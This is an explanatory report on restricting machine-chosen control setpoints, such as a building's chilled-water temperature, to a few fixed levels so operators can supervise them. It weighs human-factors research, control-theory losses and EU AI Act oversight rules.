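# Discretising machine-chosen setpoints into levels so that human operators can supervise automated control

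## What does it mean to turn a setpoint into levels?

A setpoint is the target value, such as a temperature or a flow, that a controller has to reach and hold. Discretising it means limiting an automated controller to a few fixed setpoints instead of any value in a continuous range. Office towers, data centres and chemical plants contain many such controllers, and software now chooses some of their setpoints, often more precisely than a person would bother to. The operator, who supervises this software and can accept, change or stop its actions, tends to think and speak in a few familiar steps. A machine that keeps to the same steps might be easier to follow and overrule, though less precise. Control theorists call this quantisation, and engineers often use it for reasons unrelated to people, so any benefit to the operator needs separate evidence.

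Most plants split control between two layers. In heating, ventilation and air conditioning, a supervisory layer determines setpoints at intervals of minutes to hours, and local feedback loops track them (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026, *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*). A chiller, which cools water for a building's air conditioning, has such a local loop. The water temperature is the controlled variable, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as the variable that the control system attempts to keep at the set point (*Controlled Variable*). To keep it there, the loop adjusts the manipulated variable, which NIST's *manipulated variable* entry describes as what "the control alters to initiate a change". For a chiller this is roughly how hard the compressor works, and for a heating coil it is how far the valve is open.

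Levels apply only to the upper layer. A chiller with a setpoint of exactly 8 °C still adjusts its compressor smoothly, and a thermometer in the pipe will read 7.9 or 8.1.

### The chilled-water example

The running example is a supervisory controller that can set a building's chilled water temperature anywhere from 5 to 15 °C. At the moment, 8.37 °C scores best in its calculation of energy use, comfort and any other factors the designers included.

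Now give the controller levels, a small fixed set of values that its command may take. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step size. With steps of 1 °C there are eleven levels (5, 6, 7 and so on up to 15) and the command becomes 8. With five levels 2.5 °C apart (5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15) it becomes 7.5. If $x$ is the preferred temperature and $s$ the step size, the nearest level is

$$5 + s \times \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x-5}{s}\right)$$

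so the command can land up to half a step from the preference, which is 0.5 °C in one case and 1.25 °C in the other. Whether half a step matters depends on the plant.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. The learned controller that Zhao and colleagues tested in simulation picks a chilled-water setpoint between 5.5 and 11 °C once an hour. They compared it with a fixed setpoint of 6.67 °C, which is a whole number in Fahrenheit (44 °F). People favour round numbers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional practice of holding rooms at 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. But whether a number is round depends on the unit, so a level that is familiar to an operator in one country may look arbitrary to an operator in another.

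A controller's action space is the set of all commands open to it, and granularity is how finely a designer has divided that set. Real action spaces have many dimensions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials in which DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran the cooling plants of two facilities with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At one site each command contained twelve numbers. Some were continuous, such as a temperature between 40 and 52 °F for each of three chillers. Others already came in levels, such as how many chillers to run: 0, 1, 2 or 3. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a benchmark for building control, also mixes the two kinds. By its formula, a building with two air handlers and ten zones gives the controller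 3 on/off commands and 28 continuous ones, including damper and valve positions, which this report classes as manipulated variables.

In the cooling trials, even the continuous dimensions changed in steps. The equipment could not hold arbitrary real values, so Luo and colleagues defined a step size for each dimension and allowed changes only in whole multiples of it. Every digital controller has some granularity, so the interesting question is whether the steps are coarse enough for a person to notice.

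Their trials also show why counting levels one quantity at a time can mislead. To search for good actions, the software divided each continuous dimension into candidate values. With only four values per dimension, there were around ten million combinations before any constraints removed options. An operator may be comfortable choosing among four chilled-water temperatures and still not understand a command that sets twelve things at once.

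### Three designs that put the same number on the screen

Suppose the operator's screen reads 8 °C. With steps of 1 °C, at least three different machines could be behind it.

| Design | Controller picks | Plant receives | Screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among levels only | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Continuous choice, rounded before execution | 8.37 | 8 | 8 |
| Continuous choice and action, rounded display | 8.37 | 8.37 | 8 |

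A controller that can choose only among levels picks 8 directly, without first computing a value such as 8.37. Unlike rounding, it can also score each level and take the best one, which need not be the nearest. With the coarser levels, 2.5 °C apart, an ideal temperature of 8.8 °C would round to 10, which is 1.2 degrees away, rather than 7.5, which is 1.3 away. In the plant that Zhao and colleagues simulated, however, the water pump reaches full speed above about 8 °C and the system can no longer keep the supply air cool enough. Being too warm there does more harm than being slightly too cold, so a controller that compared the two levels would probably choose 7.5. The operator of this design knows what the machine decided and what the plant is doing, but not how close the second-best level came.

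When a setpoint is rounded before execution, the command can differ from the value the controller chose. In an example from *MuFlex* (2025), a simulation platform for coordinating the power demand of several buildings, the learned controller outputs a continuous number between −1 and 1. The software multiplies it by five, rounds to a whole number, and treats the result as tenths of a degree. An output of 0.37 becomes 1.85, then 2, then a change of +0.2 °C. An operator who sees the result knows the target in force, but knows the unrounded value only to within an interval. If levels are 2.5 °C apart, a command of 7.5 covers every value from 6.25 to 8.75. The unrounded value can drift across most of that range without the operator seeing any change, and then a further tenth of a degree moves the command to 10.

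All of this assumes that the screen shows the value sent to the equipment. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the building management system ran safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it on. A screen that showed the value from before those checks would sometimes be wrong, however coarse or fine the levels.

Rounding only the display does not restrict the controller, which can still choose any value in its range. If it sends the plant a setpoint of 8.37 °C, the operator sees 8 and knows only that the setpoint is between 7.5 and 8.5. This is mostly harmless and often good practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks control rooms against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, whose 2020 revision recommends showing exactly as many significant digits as users need for their tasks. But an operator who switches to manual and enters 8, intending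 to leave the setpoint unchanged, lowers it by 0.37 °C.

A case for levels has to show that they are better than the third design, which rounds only the display. If the only problem with a setpoint of 8.37 were that it is awkward to read, a rounded display would fix it without making control any worse. Restricting the commands themselves is worthwhile only if it gives the operator something a display cannot, such as knowing exactly which setpoint is in force or being able to list in advance every command the machine might give.

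The NRC guidelines also recommend that labelled divisions on a scale come at intervals of 1, 2, 5 or 10, because users find unusual intervals hard to interpret. Steps of 2.5 °C are not on that list. The recommendation is about display scales, though, so applying it to commands is a guess.

### Naming a level or naming a change

A command can name an absolute level ("go to 8") or an increment ("go up 1 from where you are"). Both can produce the same temperature, but they give the operator different information. An operator who missed the last three commands can still fully understand an absolute level. An increment shows the direction and size of the change but means little without the present value. Increments also keep a controller on familiar levels only if it started on one, since one degree up from 8.37 is 9.37.

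*MuFlex* justified increments by their effects on equipment and learning, not on operators. The controller set the temperature of the air leaving the air handler, which could range from 10 to 15 °C with a precision of 0.1 °C. Absolute levels would have required 51 options for this variable alone, and the controller had 24 variables, so the designers kept its output continuous. They first considered mapping that output onto the whole range as an absolute setpoint, but the setpoint then swung wildly and could be 10 °C at one decision, 15 °C at the next and 11 °C at the one after. With increments, the controller could move the previous setpoint by at most 0.5 °C in either direction, in steps of 0.1 °C, every 15 minutes. Crossing the full range therefore took at least ten decisions, or two and a half hours.

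That smoother behaviour came from the cap on how far the setpoint could move at once, not from discretisation. The setpoint could still settle on any tenth of a degree between 10 and 15, and a cap of half a degree would also smooth the behaviour of a continuous controller.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that a controller they trained to manage a tank of chilled water learned much more easily when its action was a rate of charging, with zero meaning "no intervention", than when it had to set a target for the chiller load. This finding is about training software, but people use increments too. The NRC guidelines recommend that each press of an on-screen arrow button change a value by a uniform amount.

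### Coarse in value, coarse in time

How finely a controller can choose a setpoint is separate from how often it may change it. One controller could pick 8.37 °C and hold it all day, which is fine in value but coarse in time, while another could switch between 7.5 and 10 °C every minute. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, the controller issued a command every five minutes, up to 288 a day, but a separate rule kept chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. The order in which the chillers ran could change only every few weeks, and the team left that decision out of the trial because its timescale was so different from the others.

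The two kinds of coarseness are hard to separate in practice, because levels reduce how often the command changes even when nobody limits its timing. If the preferred temperature moves from 8.1 to 8.3 to 7.9 °C over three hours, a controller with 1 °C steps commands 8 °C throughout and the operator sees no change. (Near a boundary the opposite happens, and a wobble between 8.49 and 8.51 °C moves the command back and forth by a full degree.) An operator who finds the coarse controller easier to follow may simply be responding to fewer changes, and holding a continuous setpoint for three hours at a time might have worked as well. A study comparing coarse and fine commands has to keep the frequency of changes the same to determine whether the coarser levels or the less frequent changes helped.

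### What the operator does with the number

Operators handle these commands in one of three ways. They enter recommended values by hand, approve values that the machine then carries out, or watch the machine act and intervene when something looks wrong. These roles simplify a scheme that O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) drew up for nuclear power plants in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*. The scheme has five grades: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. (It calls the grades "levels", a different use of the word from the one here.) Entering values by hand is close to the first two grades. Approving values corresponds to operation by consent. Watching and intervening covers the last two grades, although under operation by exception people must still approve critical decisions.

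Google's data centres went from the first role to the last. In 2016 a system began recommending cooling settings, which operators checked and implemented themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned some useful practices from the system but said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Levels might have reduced that effort, since operators don't need to re-enter a recommendation that stays at 8 °C all afternoon. Google instead eliminated manual entry with a later system that acted directly every five minutes and let operators leave AI control at any time. When settings are entered by hand, the operator may also do the discretising. An operator who reads 8.37 and keys in 8 has informally created the second design, and the software may have no record of the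 change unless it reads the setpoint back.

*IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control platform for indoor farming in which operators approve the system's recommendations. One sample recommendation is to lower the night temperature by 1.5 °C. It comes with a reason (the gap between day and night is too small for that week of flowering) and a confidence of 76%, and is based on 23 similar growing cycles. The operator can accept it, dismiss it, schedule it or ask for an explanation. The 1.5 °C change is a coarse increment, but the reason given may be what makes it easy for a grower to judge. Granularity still affects approval fairly directly, because an experienced person can have an opinion on whether to choose 7.5 or 10, but few people have one on 8.37 versus 8.52.

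In the watching role, the operator sees a command that is already in force. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, operators flipped a switch to put the learned controller in charge, and either they or the developers could disable it if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) defines an intervention as temporary. The person pauses the process, takes over the fine control for a while or changes a threshold, and the automation then resumes without anyone having to remember to turn it back on. By that definition, the switch at the cooling plants is cruder than an intervention, because somebody had to flip it again to bring the controller back. Herrmann adds that people should not have to monitor such a system in detail, because a system that needs routine correction should be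 reconfigured or replaced.

An operator who checks on the automation only occasionally has to judge from a few glances whether its current command is right. O'Hara and colleagues hold that operators need to be able to predict what the automation will do in different contexts to make that judgement, and they expect simpler automation to help. They discussed complexity in general, not the number of values a command can take.

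## Why might a few levels be easier to supervise?

Whether fewer commands make automation simpler, in the sense that O'Hara and colleagues had in mind, depends on what the operator has to do with each one. A controller is legible if its operator can tell from its commands what it is doing and intends. Asking operators whether they understand is a poor test, since people can feel they understand a machine and be wrong. It is safer to check four things that an operator should be able to do:

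1. State the action taken. Blank the screen after a glance and ask which setpoint is in force.
2. Predict the next one. Pause a simulation and ask what the controller will command next.
3. Spot a wrong one. Slip in some bad commands, then count how many the operator catches and how many good ones the operator rejects.
4. Override it in time. Compare how long the operator takes to correct a bad command with how long the plant takes to come to harm.

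An operator who can predict a setpoint may still fail to notice that it is wrong. For example, if a failed sensor leaves a chiller's setpoint stuck at 8 °C, the operator can state and predict it perfectly, and may miss the fault because the setpoint is so predictable.

Coarse levels also raise prediction scores by making it easier to guess correctly. Someone guessing at random is right 20% of the time with five levels, about 9% with eleven, and about 1% with the 101 settings from 5 to 15 °C in steps of 0.1 °C. A fair comparison would measure the error in degrees or correct for guessing. It would also need to focus on moments just before the setpoint changes, because predicting "no change" is usually right when the controller rarely changes it.

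Herrmann wants the override interface to show operators which interventions are possible and let them start, finish and sometimes undo one quickly, rather than offer only a stop button. Levels help a little here, since an operator who thinks 7.5 °C is wrong has a short list of alternatives. But Herrmann also wants people to know why the automation is going wrong, and the number of levels doesn't affect that. For example, if a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver should know whether its sensors can't detect the soil or its software is misinterpreting their data.

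### Legible and predictable robots

Roboticists use "legible" more narrowly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish it from "predictable". Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups side by side. The direct path is predictable, but for much of the way an onlooker can't tell which cup the arm is heading for. Swinging wide to one side reveals the goal early, but nobody would have expected that path. The researchers modelled observers as assuming that the robot acts efficiently, and their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

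A chiller controller is predictable, roughly, if operators can predict its next command, and legible if they can infer its current goal from a setpoint, such as saving energy or protecting comfort. Coarse steps might make the goal easier to infer. A jump from 7.5 to 10 °C on a mild evening looks like saving energy, whereas a move from 8.37 to 8.52 °C could serve almost any purpose.

There are two good reasons to be cautious about the analogy between rounding setpoints and exaggerating a robot's motion. First, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a robot arm's motion helped novices recognise its goal only up to a point, after which the motion confused them and they became less confident about the robot's intent. Second, a robot exaggerates in the direction of its goal, which rounding does not reliably do. Near a boundary between levels, two nearly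 identical calculations can round in opposite directions, and an operator could read opposite intentions into them.

### What Miller's seven covers

People who want few levels often cite *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). It reviews experiments on absolute judgement, in which a person identifies one stimulus from a known set with nothing to compare it against. In one experiment, listeners assigned numbers to tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

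Miller expressed performance in bits, where each doubling of the number of equally likely alternatives adds one bit. For pitch, performance levelled off at about 2.5 bits however many tones the experimenter added, which is equivalent to sorting tones into six categories without error. People could distinguish about five categories of loudness and four of saltiness. The average across all the stimuli he considered was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a range from 3 to 15 categories.

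Miller's limit applies when an operator has to judge an unlabelled magnitude, such as the pitch of an alarm or a shade on a colour map. Operators can easily tell a printed 8.37 from a printed 8.52, so the limit doesn't show that five chilled-water levels are fine and eleven are too many. The closest of Miller's cases to a control room is a pointer between two scale marks, where people could distinguish 10 to 15 positions, about enough for all eleven levels. Miller also pointed out that people can get around the limit by comparing stimuli with each other, as an operator can with a trend chart.

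In the pointer experiment, people conveyed about the same amount of information whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with positions that actually occurred. Restricting the answers did not sharpen their perception, which counts against a simple case for rounding.

Miller's findings on memory are more relevant to supervision than his findings on judgement. Immediate memory holds a limited number of items, or "chunks", and people can repeat back about seven decimal digits. The commands 8.37, 8.52 and 8.41 contain nine digits in total, but only three when rounded to 8, 9 and 8. Rounding could help an operator report what the machine did recently without looking it up. However, what counts as a chunk depends on learning, so someone who has seen 8.37 every day for a year may remember it as one item. Miller thought it was a coincidence that seven appeared in both judgement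 and memory, and neither result makes seven the right number of levels.

### How much time fewer choices save

The Hick-Hyman law concerns speed. In experiments published in 1952 and 1953, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman asked people to respond as fast as they could when one of several lights came on. Hick's participants pressed a matching key and Hyman's spoke the light's name. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. For $n$ equally likely alternatives, a common form is

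$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

where $a$ is the time that seeing and responding take anyway and $b$ is the extra time per bit. (Hick used $n+1$ in place of $n$, to allow for the possibility that no light comes on.) Take $a$ as 0.2 seconds and $b$ as 0.15, which are illustrative values. Five levels then give 0.55 seconds, eleven give 0.72, and 101 tenths of a degree give 1.20. Replacing tenths of a degree with five levels saves about two thirds of a second. That might matter in a cockpit, but not in a building where the setpoint changes once an hour.

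Hyman also made some lights more likely than others, and found that reaction time followed the average information in the signal, which equals $\log_2 n$ when all $n$ signals are equally likely. Suppose a five-level controller commands 7.5 °C 90% of the time and each of the other levels 2.5% of the time. Compared with five equally likely levels, the average information falls from 2.32 bits to 0.67 and the expected reaction time from 0.55 seconds to 0.30. A fine-grained controller that nearly always holds the same setpoint could therefore be easier to supervise than a five-level controller that changes level unpredictably.

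Another reason these experiments transfer badly to control rooms is that each light had one correct response, which the participants knew in advance. An operator who sees a setpoint of 10 °C may need to do nothing, or may need to think for ten minutes. Setpoints are also displayed as numerals, and the effect shrinks when the response is very familiar, such as naming a numeral. The psychologist G. H. Mowbray found in 1960 that people named a numeral about as fast from a set of ten as from a set of two.

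### Names, procedures and visible steps

The more convincing arguments for levels are about communication. An operator can say "go to eight" over a bad telephone line and have a colleague repeat it back, and there are fewer digits to mishear than in 8.37. Air traffic controllers already use a standard vocabulary of instructions, but that may not make an optimiser's plans understandable to them. Pilots have also misread advisories drawn from a small set.

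Levels can also have names, such as "night" or "economy". Names help, but they take practice. Miller described an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people who could repeat back about nine binary digits to group the digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5, for example. After five or ten minutes of study, every grouping scheme had increased their memory span, but by less than Smith expected, apparently because they lost digits while translating. After drilling himself thoroughly, Smith could repeat about 40. An operator who has to stop and work out what "economy" means would probably be better off with the numerical setpoint.

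Levels also work well with written procedures. A plant's instructions could list what to check at each of five chilled-water temperatures, and the operator could find the line that matches the controller's command. A procedure for a continuous range would need thresholds ("above 9 °C, check the humidity"), which work nearly as well. The advantage of levels is that engineers can try out all five before the controller uses them.

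Levels may also make slow drift easier to notice. Suppose a continuous controller raises its setpoint by 0.02 °C every five minutes. After ten hours the setpoint has gone from 8 to 10.4 °C, though no single change was large enough for anybody to notice. With 1 °C steps, the operator sees two moves, from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10, and the software can log each one or ask for an acknowledgement. A rounded display would show the same two moves, but the target itself stays constant between them only if the controller is restricted to levels.

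A physical control can make changes visible too. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes switches and knobs that the automation moves, such as a light switch that flips when home-automation software turns off the light. A person can see the state and override it in the same place. A five-position selector for chilled water would fit the idea, but this kind of visibility doesn't require levels either, since one of the paper's existing examples, the motorised slider on an audio mixing desk, moves continuously. Goedicke and colleagues have early prototypes and have not established that the controls work better than a screen.

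### Three setpoints, 125 combinations

So far the operator has had one setpoint to follow. If the controller also sets the supply air temperature and the water flow, and each of the three setpoints has five levels, there are $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ possible commands. That is more than the 101 available for a single setpoint in tenths of a degree.

In a further experiment that Miller reported, Irwin Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a sound, including its pitch, loudness and location, with five values each. This made 15,625 possible sounds, and listeners rated all six properties each time. Their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, equivalent to identifying about 150 sounds without error. That averages 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than is needed to tell high from low. Adding properties increased the total information people could take in but made them less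 accurate on each property.

An operator's task is easier than that of those listeners, because the three numbers stay on the screen and can be read one at a time. The operator can therefore still state the current command, despite the number of possible combinations. Judging the command is harder, and the difficulty depends largely on whether the setpoints interact. If each has its own separate effect, the operator has fifteen levels to learn. If warm water is acceptable only with a high flow, the operator has to know about combinations, and will not see all 125 equally often. A controller that tried a new combination every hour would need more than five days to get through them all, and a real one would use a few repeatedly and leave the rest unfamiliar to the operator.

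Using fewer levels has a limited benefit, because even three levels for each of the three setpoints give 27 combinations. Limiting what can change at once makes the next command easier to predict than reducing the number of levels does. If the controller may change only one setpoint at a time, an operator who knows the current command has at most 13 possibilities to consider for the next one (four other levels for each setpoint, or no change). If the controller may also move a setpoint only to a neighbouring level, there are at most seven. Such rules would also help with a continuous controller, as would a cap on how far a setpoint may move at once.

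### Few commands, more evidence

Experiments on transparency, meaning how much the automation shows about its situation and reasoning, give some idea of what people need to spot a wrong command. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, ran an online simulation in which people searched buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but wearing light armour when gunmen were present added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, which participants didn't know.

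At low transparency, people saw the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. Among 196 participants, decisions were best at high transparency and worst at low transparency, but people responded more slowly when they had the images. When software adjusted the amount of detail to each person's estimated trust and workload, the results fell between those for low and high transparency.

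The effect on trust depended on the situation. In most conditions, high transparency was the most likely to move people from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues saw this as a benefit because it helped people avoid following bad advice. But they inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation, so "trust" here means something close to compliance.

The robot had only two possible recommendations in every condition, which is about as coarse as an action space can be. People still made better decisions when they could look at the thermal images, so knowing exactly what the machine recommends is not enough to judge whether it is right.

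Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) found something similar with another two-way choice in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants decided whether to continue or abort a simulated Mars landing, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's verdict. Some first studied the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. Each of the two phases had 90 participants, and in the second the AI was right 60% of the time. Those who got the context first made better judgements and more accurately identified where the AI failed. Participants had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have overridden the AI quickly.

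Both experiments varied the information shown with a command but kept the number of possible commands fixed, so they can't show whether two commands are easier to supervise than twenty. They do suggest that a chiller operator who sees "10 °C" would benefit from also seeing the outdoor temperature and the cooling load, in as much detail as the operator has time to use.

### What EU law will require

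The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* of the Act (European Commission), providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

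Most of this matches the abilities to state, spot and override. Article 14 does not explicitly mention predicting the next action, although "unexpected performance" is hard to detect without some expectation of what the system will do. The article sets no limit on how many values a command may take.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

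Many setpoint controllers will probably fall outside Article 14. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, but under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software intended solely for performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. An office chiller optimiser that only saves energy fits that description. A controller that sets the temperature of a chemical reactor is harder to classify, because the amended definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

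Providers who do have to comply lack an agreed way to prove it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that European standards bodies had published one supporting standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to test operators to find out whether they would press it in time.

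## What does coarse control cost?

Restricting a controller to levels does no harm when the setpoint it would have chosen is one of them, and often does little when it isn't. In many processes, the loss grows slowly near the best setpoint and faster further away. Engineers often approximate this loss as $k e^2$, where $e$ is the distance from the best setpoint in degrees and $k$ is the loss from being one degree off.

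Suppose the best chilled-water temperature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 °C. After rounding to the nearest level, the error is equally likely to be anything from minus half a step to plus half a step. With $s$ as the step size, the average extra cost is

$$\frac{1}{s}\int_{-s/2}^{s/2} k e^2 \, de = \frac{k s^2}{12}$$

The worst case, an error of exactly half a step, costs $k s^2/4$, three times the average.

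| Levels from 5 to 15 °C | Step size | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 °C | 2.08k | 6.25k |
| 5 | 2.5 °C | 0.52k | 1.56k |
| 11 | 1 °C | 0.083k | 0.25k |
| 21 | 0.5 °C | 0.021k | 0.063k |

Halving the step size cuts the loss to a quarter, so the first few extra levels save far more than later ones. If being one degree off adds 1% to the energy bill, using five levels adds about 0.5% on average, and using eleven adds less than 0.1%.

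The controller's own errors may well matter more than the rounding. If its estimate of the best temperature is typically wrong by 1 °C, that error alone costs about $k$, twelve times as much as rounding to whole degrees. The second decimal place in 8.37 is then mostly noise, and rounding it away loses almost nothing.

The average loss depends on the best value varying. If it stays near 8.75 °C all summer, a controller with 2.5 °C steps incurs a loss close to the worst case of 1.56k every day.

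### When the best value sits on a limit

The formula also fails when the cost curve isn't bowl-shaped. *Self-optimizing control*, a set of lecture slides, compares two runners who want to finish as fast as possible. A sprinter should simply run at full power. A marathon runner does best at some level below full power, and a little more or less than that makes only a small difference.

A process plant's best operating conditions often lie on several limits at once, but disturbances force the plant to keep some distance from those limits, according to Figueroa and Bahri in *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control*. Engineers call this distance back-off. Skogestad notes in *Work on self-optimizing control* that any back-off from a limit on which the optimum lies causes a loss.

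Levels add to the back-off. Suppose warmer water is always cheaper, by an amount $c$ per degree, up to a limit that moves with the weather. Rounding to the nearest level would exceed the limit about half the time, so the controller has to take the next level below it. This leaves a gap of anywhere from zero to a full step $s$. The average loss is $cs/2$, which is 1.25c with five levels, 0.5c with eleven and 0.25c with 21. Halving the step size only halves this loss, so fine steps remain worthwhile for longer. If the limit never moves, a designer can avoid the loss by putting a level at the limit.

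The formula also fails when being too warm is much worse than being too cold, as in the simulated plant with the overstretched water pump, because it uses a single $k$ for errors in both directions.

### Steady offsets and cycling

So far we have treated the loss as static, as if the plant settled immediately at each new setpoint. Using levels also changes how the plant behaves over time.

Suppose the best temperature stays at 8.37 °C all week and the controller has 1 °C steps. It can hold 8 °C with a steady offset of 0.37 °C, which costs $0.37^2 k$, or about 0.14k. But many controllers add up past errors and keep adjusting until the average error is zero. With only whole degrees available, such a controller alternates between 8 and 9 °C, spending 37% of its time at 9.

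Whether that is better depends on how quickly the plant responds. If the water temperature follows every switch, the average loss is $0.37 \times 0.63 \times k$, about 0.23k, which is worse than the steady offset. If a large tank smooths out the switches, the rooms receive water very close to 8.37 °C and the loss nearly disappears. Old thermostats rely on the same smoothing when they heat a room with a boiler that can only be on or off. However, the operator sees the setpoint keep changing even when conditions in the building are steady.

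A repeating pattern like this is called a limit cycle. *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control* (Fu and Xie, 2005) credits the control theorist Rudolf Kalman with pointing out in 1956 that restricting a stabilising controller to finitely many levels produces limit cycles and chaotic behaviour. Rapid, irregular switching is called chattering.

Coarse levels delay corrections and make them larger. If the preferred temperature starts at 7.5 °C and rises by half a degree an hour, a controller that rounds to the nearest 2.5 °C makes no change for two and a half hours, then jumps to 10 °C. With 1 °C steps and a start at 8 °C, the first correction comes after one hour and is only 1 °C. Switching between levels also wears out valves, relays and compressors. Hysteresis, which keeps the present level until the preferred value has moved clearly past the boundary, reduces this wear but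 lengthens the delay.

### How few levels can hold an unstable process?

A building with the wrong chilled-water setpoint wastes energy or gets too warm, but its temperature settles. In an unstable process, a small deviation grows until something stops it. In some chemical reactors, for example, heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. With too few levels, no controller can keep such a process within bounds.

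Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out how many levels are enough. In their simplest model, the deviation from target $x_n$ changes at each step according to

$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + z_n - u_n$$

where $u_n$ is the correction and $z_n$ a random disturbance. The number $a$ is the eigenvalue of the process, the factor by which a deviation grows in one step if nobody intervenes. The controller doesn't see $x_n$ itself. It receives one of $M$ possible messages about it and remembers the earlier ones. The smallest $M$ that works is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one.

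With an eigenvalue of 5, a deviation of 1 becomes 5, then 25, then 125. The theorem requires six levels because each message must reduce the controller's uncertainty by more than the system then increases it. Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies in a certain interval. A message with $M$ possible values narrows this to one of $M$ equal parts, which grows fivefold by the next step. With four levels, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 5/4 at every step. With five, it stays the same, and each new disturbance adds to it. With six, it shrinks to 5/6 of its previous size, which leaves some room for disturbances.

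*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) gives the condition in bits, known as the data-rate theorem. The messages must carry more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step, which is about 2.32 for an eigenvalue of $a = 5$. If a process has several unstable eigenvalues (those larger than 1 in magnitude), the bits required for each are added together.

When disturbances have a known maximum size, six fixed commands are enough to keep the deviation within limits. Suppose no disturbance exceeds 1 and the commands are −25, −15, −5, 5, 15 and 25. A deviation between 4 and 6 gets the command 25. The deviation grows to between 20 and 30, the command reduces it to between −5 and 5, and the disturbance leaves it between −6 and 6. The other five commands cover the rest of the range in the same way, so a deviation that starts within 6 stays there.

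Staying within 6 is poor control, however, when no single disturbance is larger than 1. The same calculation with $M$ levels gives a limit of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 5/M}$$

which is 6 for six levels, 2 for ten and about 1.1 for fifty. A controller that could measure and correct the deviation exactly would keep it within 1. The theorem therefore gives the point at which control becomes possible, and a plant that has to run well needs more. *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar pattern for a worst-case measure of performance. A strict performance requirement can demand a higher data rate than stability does, and as the requirement loosens, the stability condition takes over.

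The number of levels needed also depends on how often the controller acts. A deviation that grows fivefold in an hour grows about 2.24 times in half an hour and 1.50 times in fifteen minutes. Three levels are then enough if the controller acts every half hour, and two if it acts every fifteen minutes. But a controller that chooses between two levels every fifteen minutes may be no easier for an operator to follow than one that chooses among six every hour.

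For a stable process, the data-rate theorem sets no minimum. Kostina and colleagues point out that when $a$ is below 1, the deviation stays bounded even if the controller does nothing. This applies to most supervisory setpoints, since the local loops below them already keep the equipment stable. The rounding formula is therefore more useful than the theorem for judging how much performance is lost by choosing five chilled-water temperatures instead of eleven.

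### Levels that change their meaning

The six commands stop working if a disturbance is larger than expected. Suppose a shock pushes the deviation to 8. The strongest command, 25, leaves a deviation of $5 \times 8 - 25 = 15$, and using it again at the next step leaves 50. Adding more fixed levels only raises the deviation at which control is lost. Kostina and colleagues cite a proof that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no fixed set of levels keeps the average squared deviation bounded, however many levels it contains.

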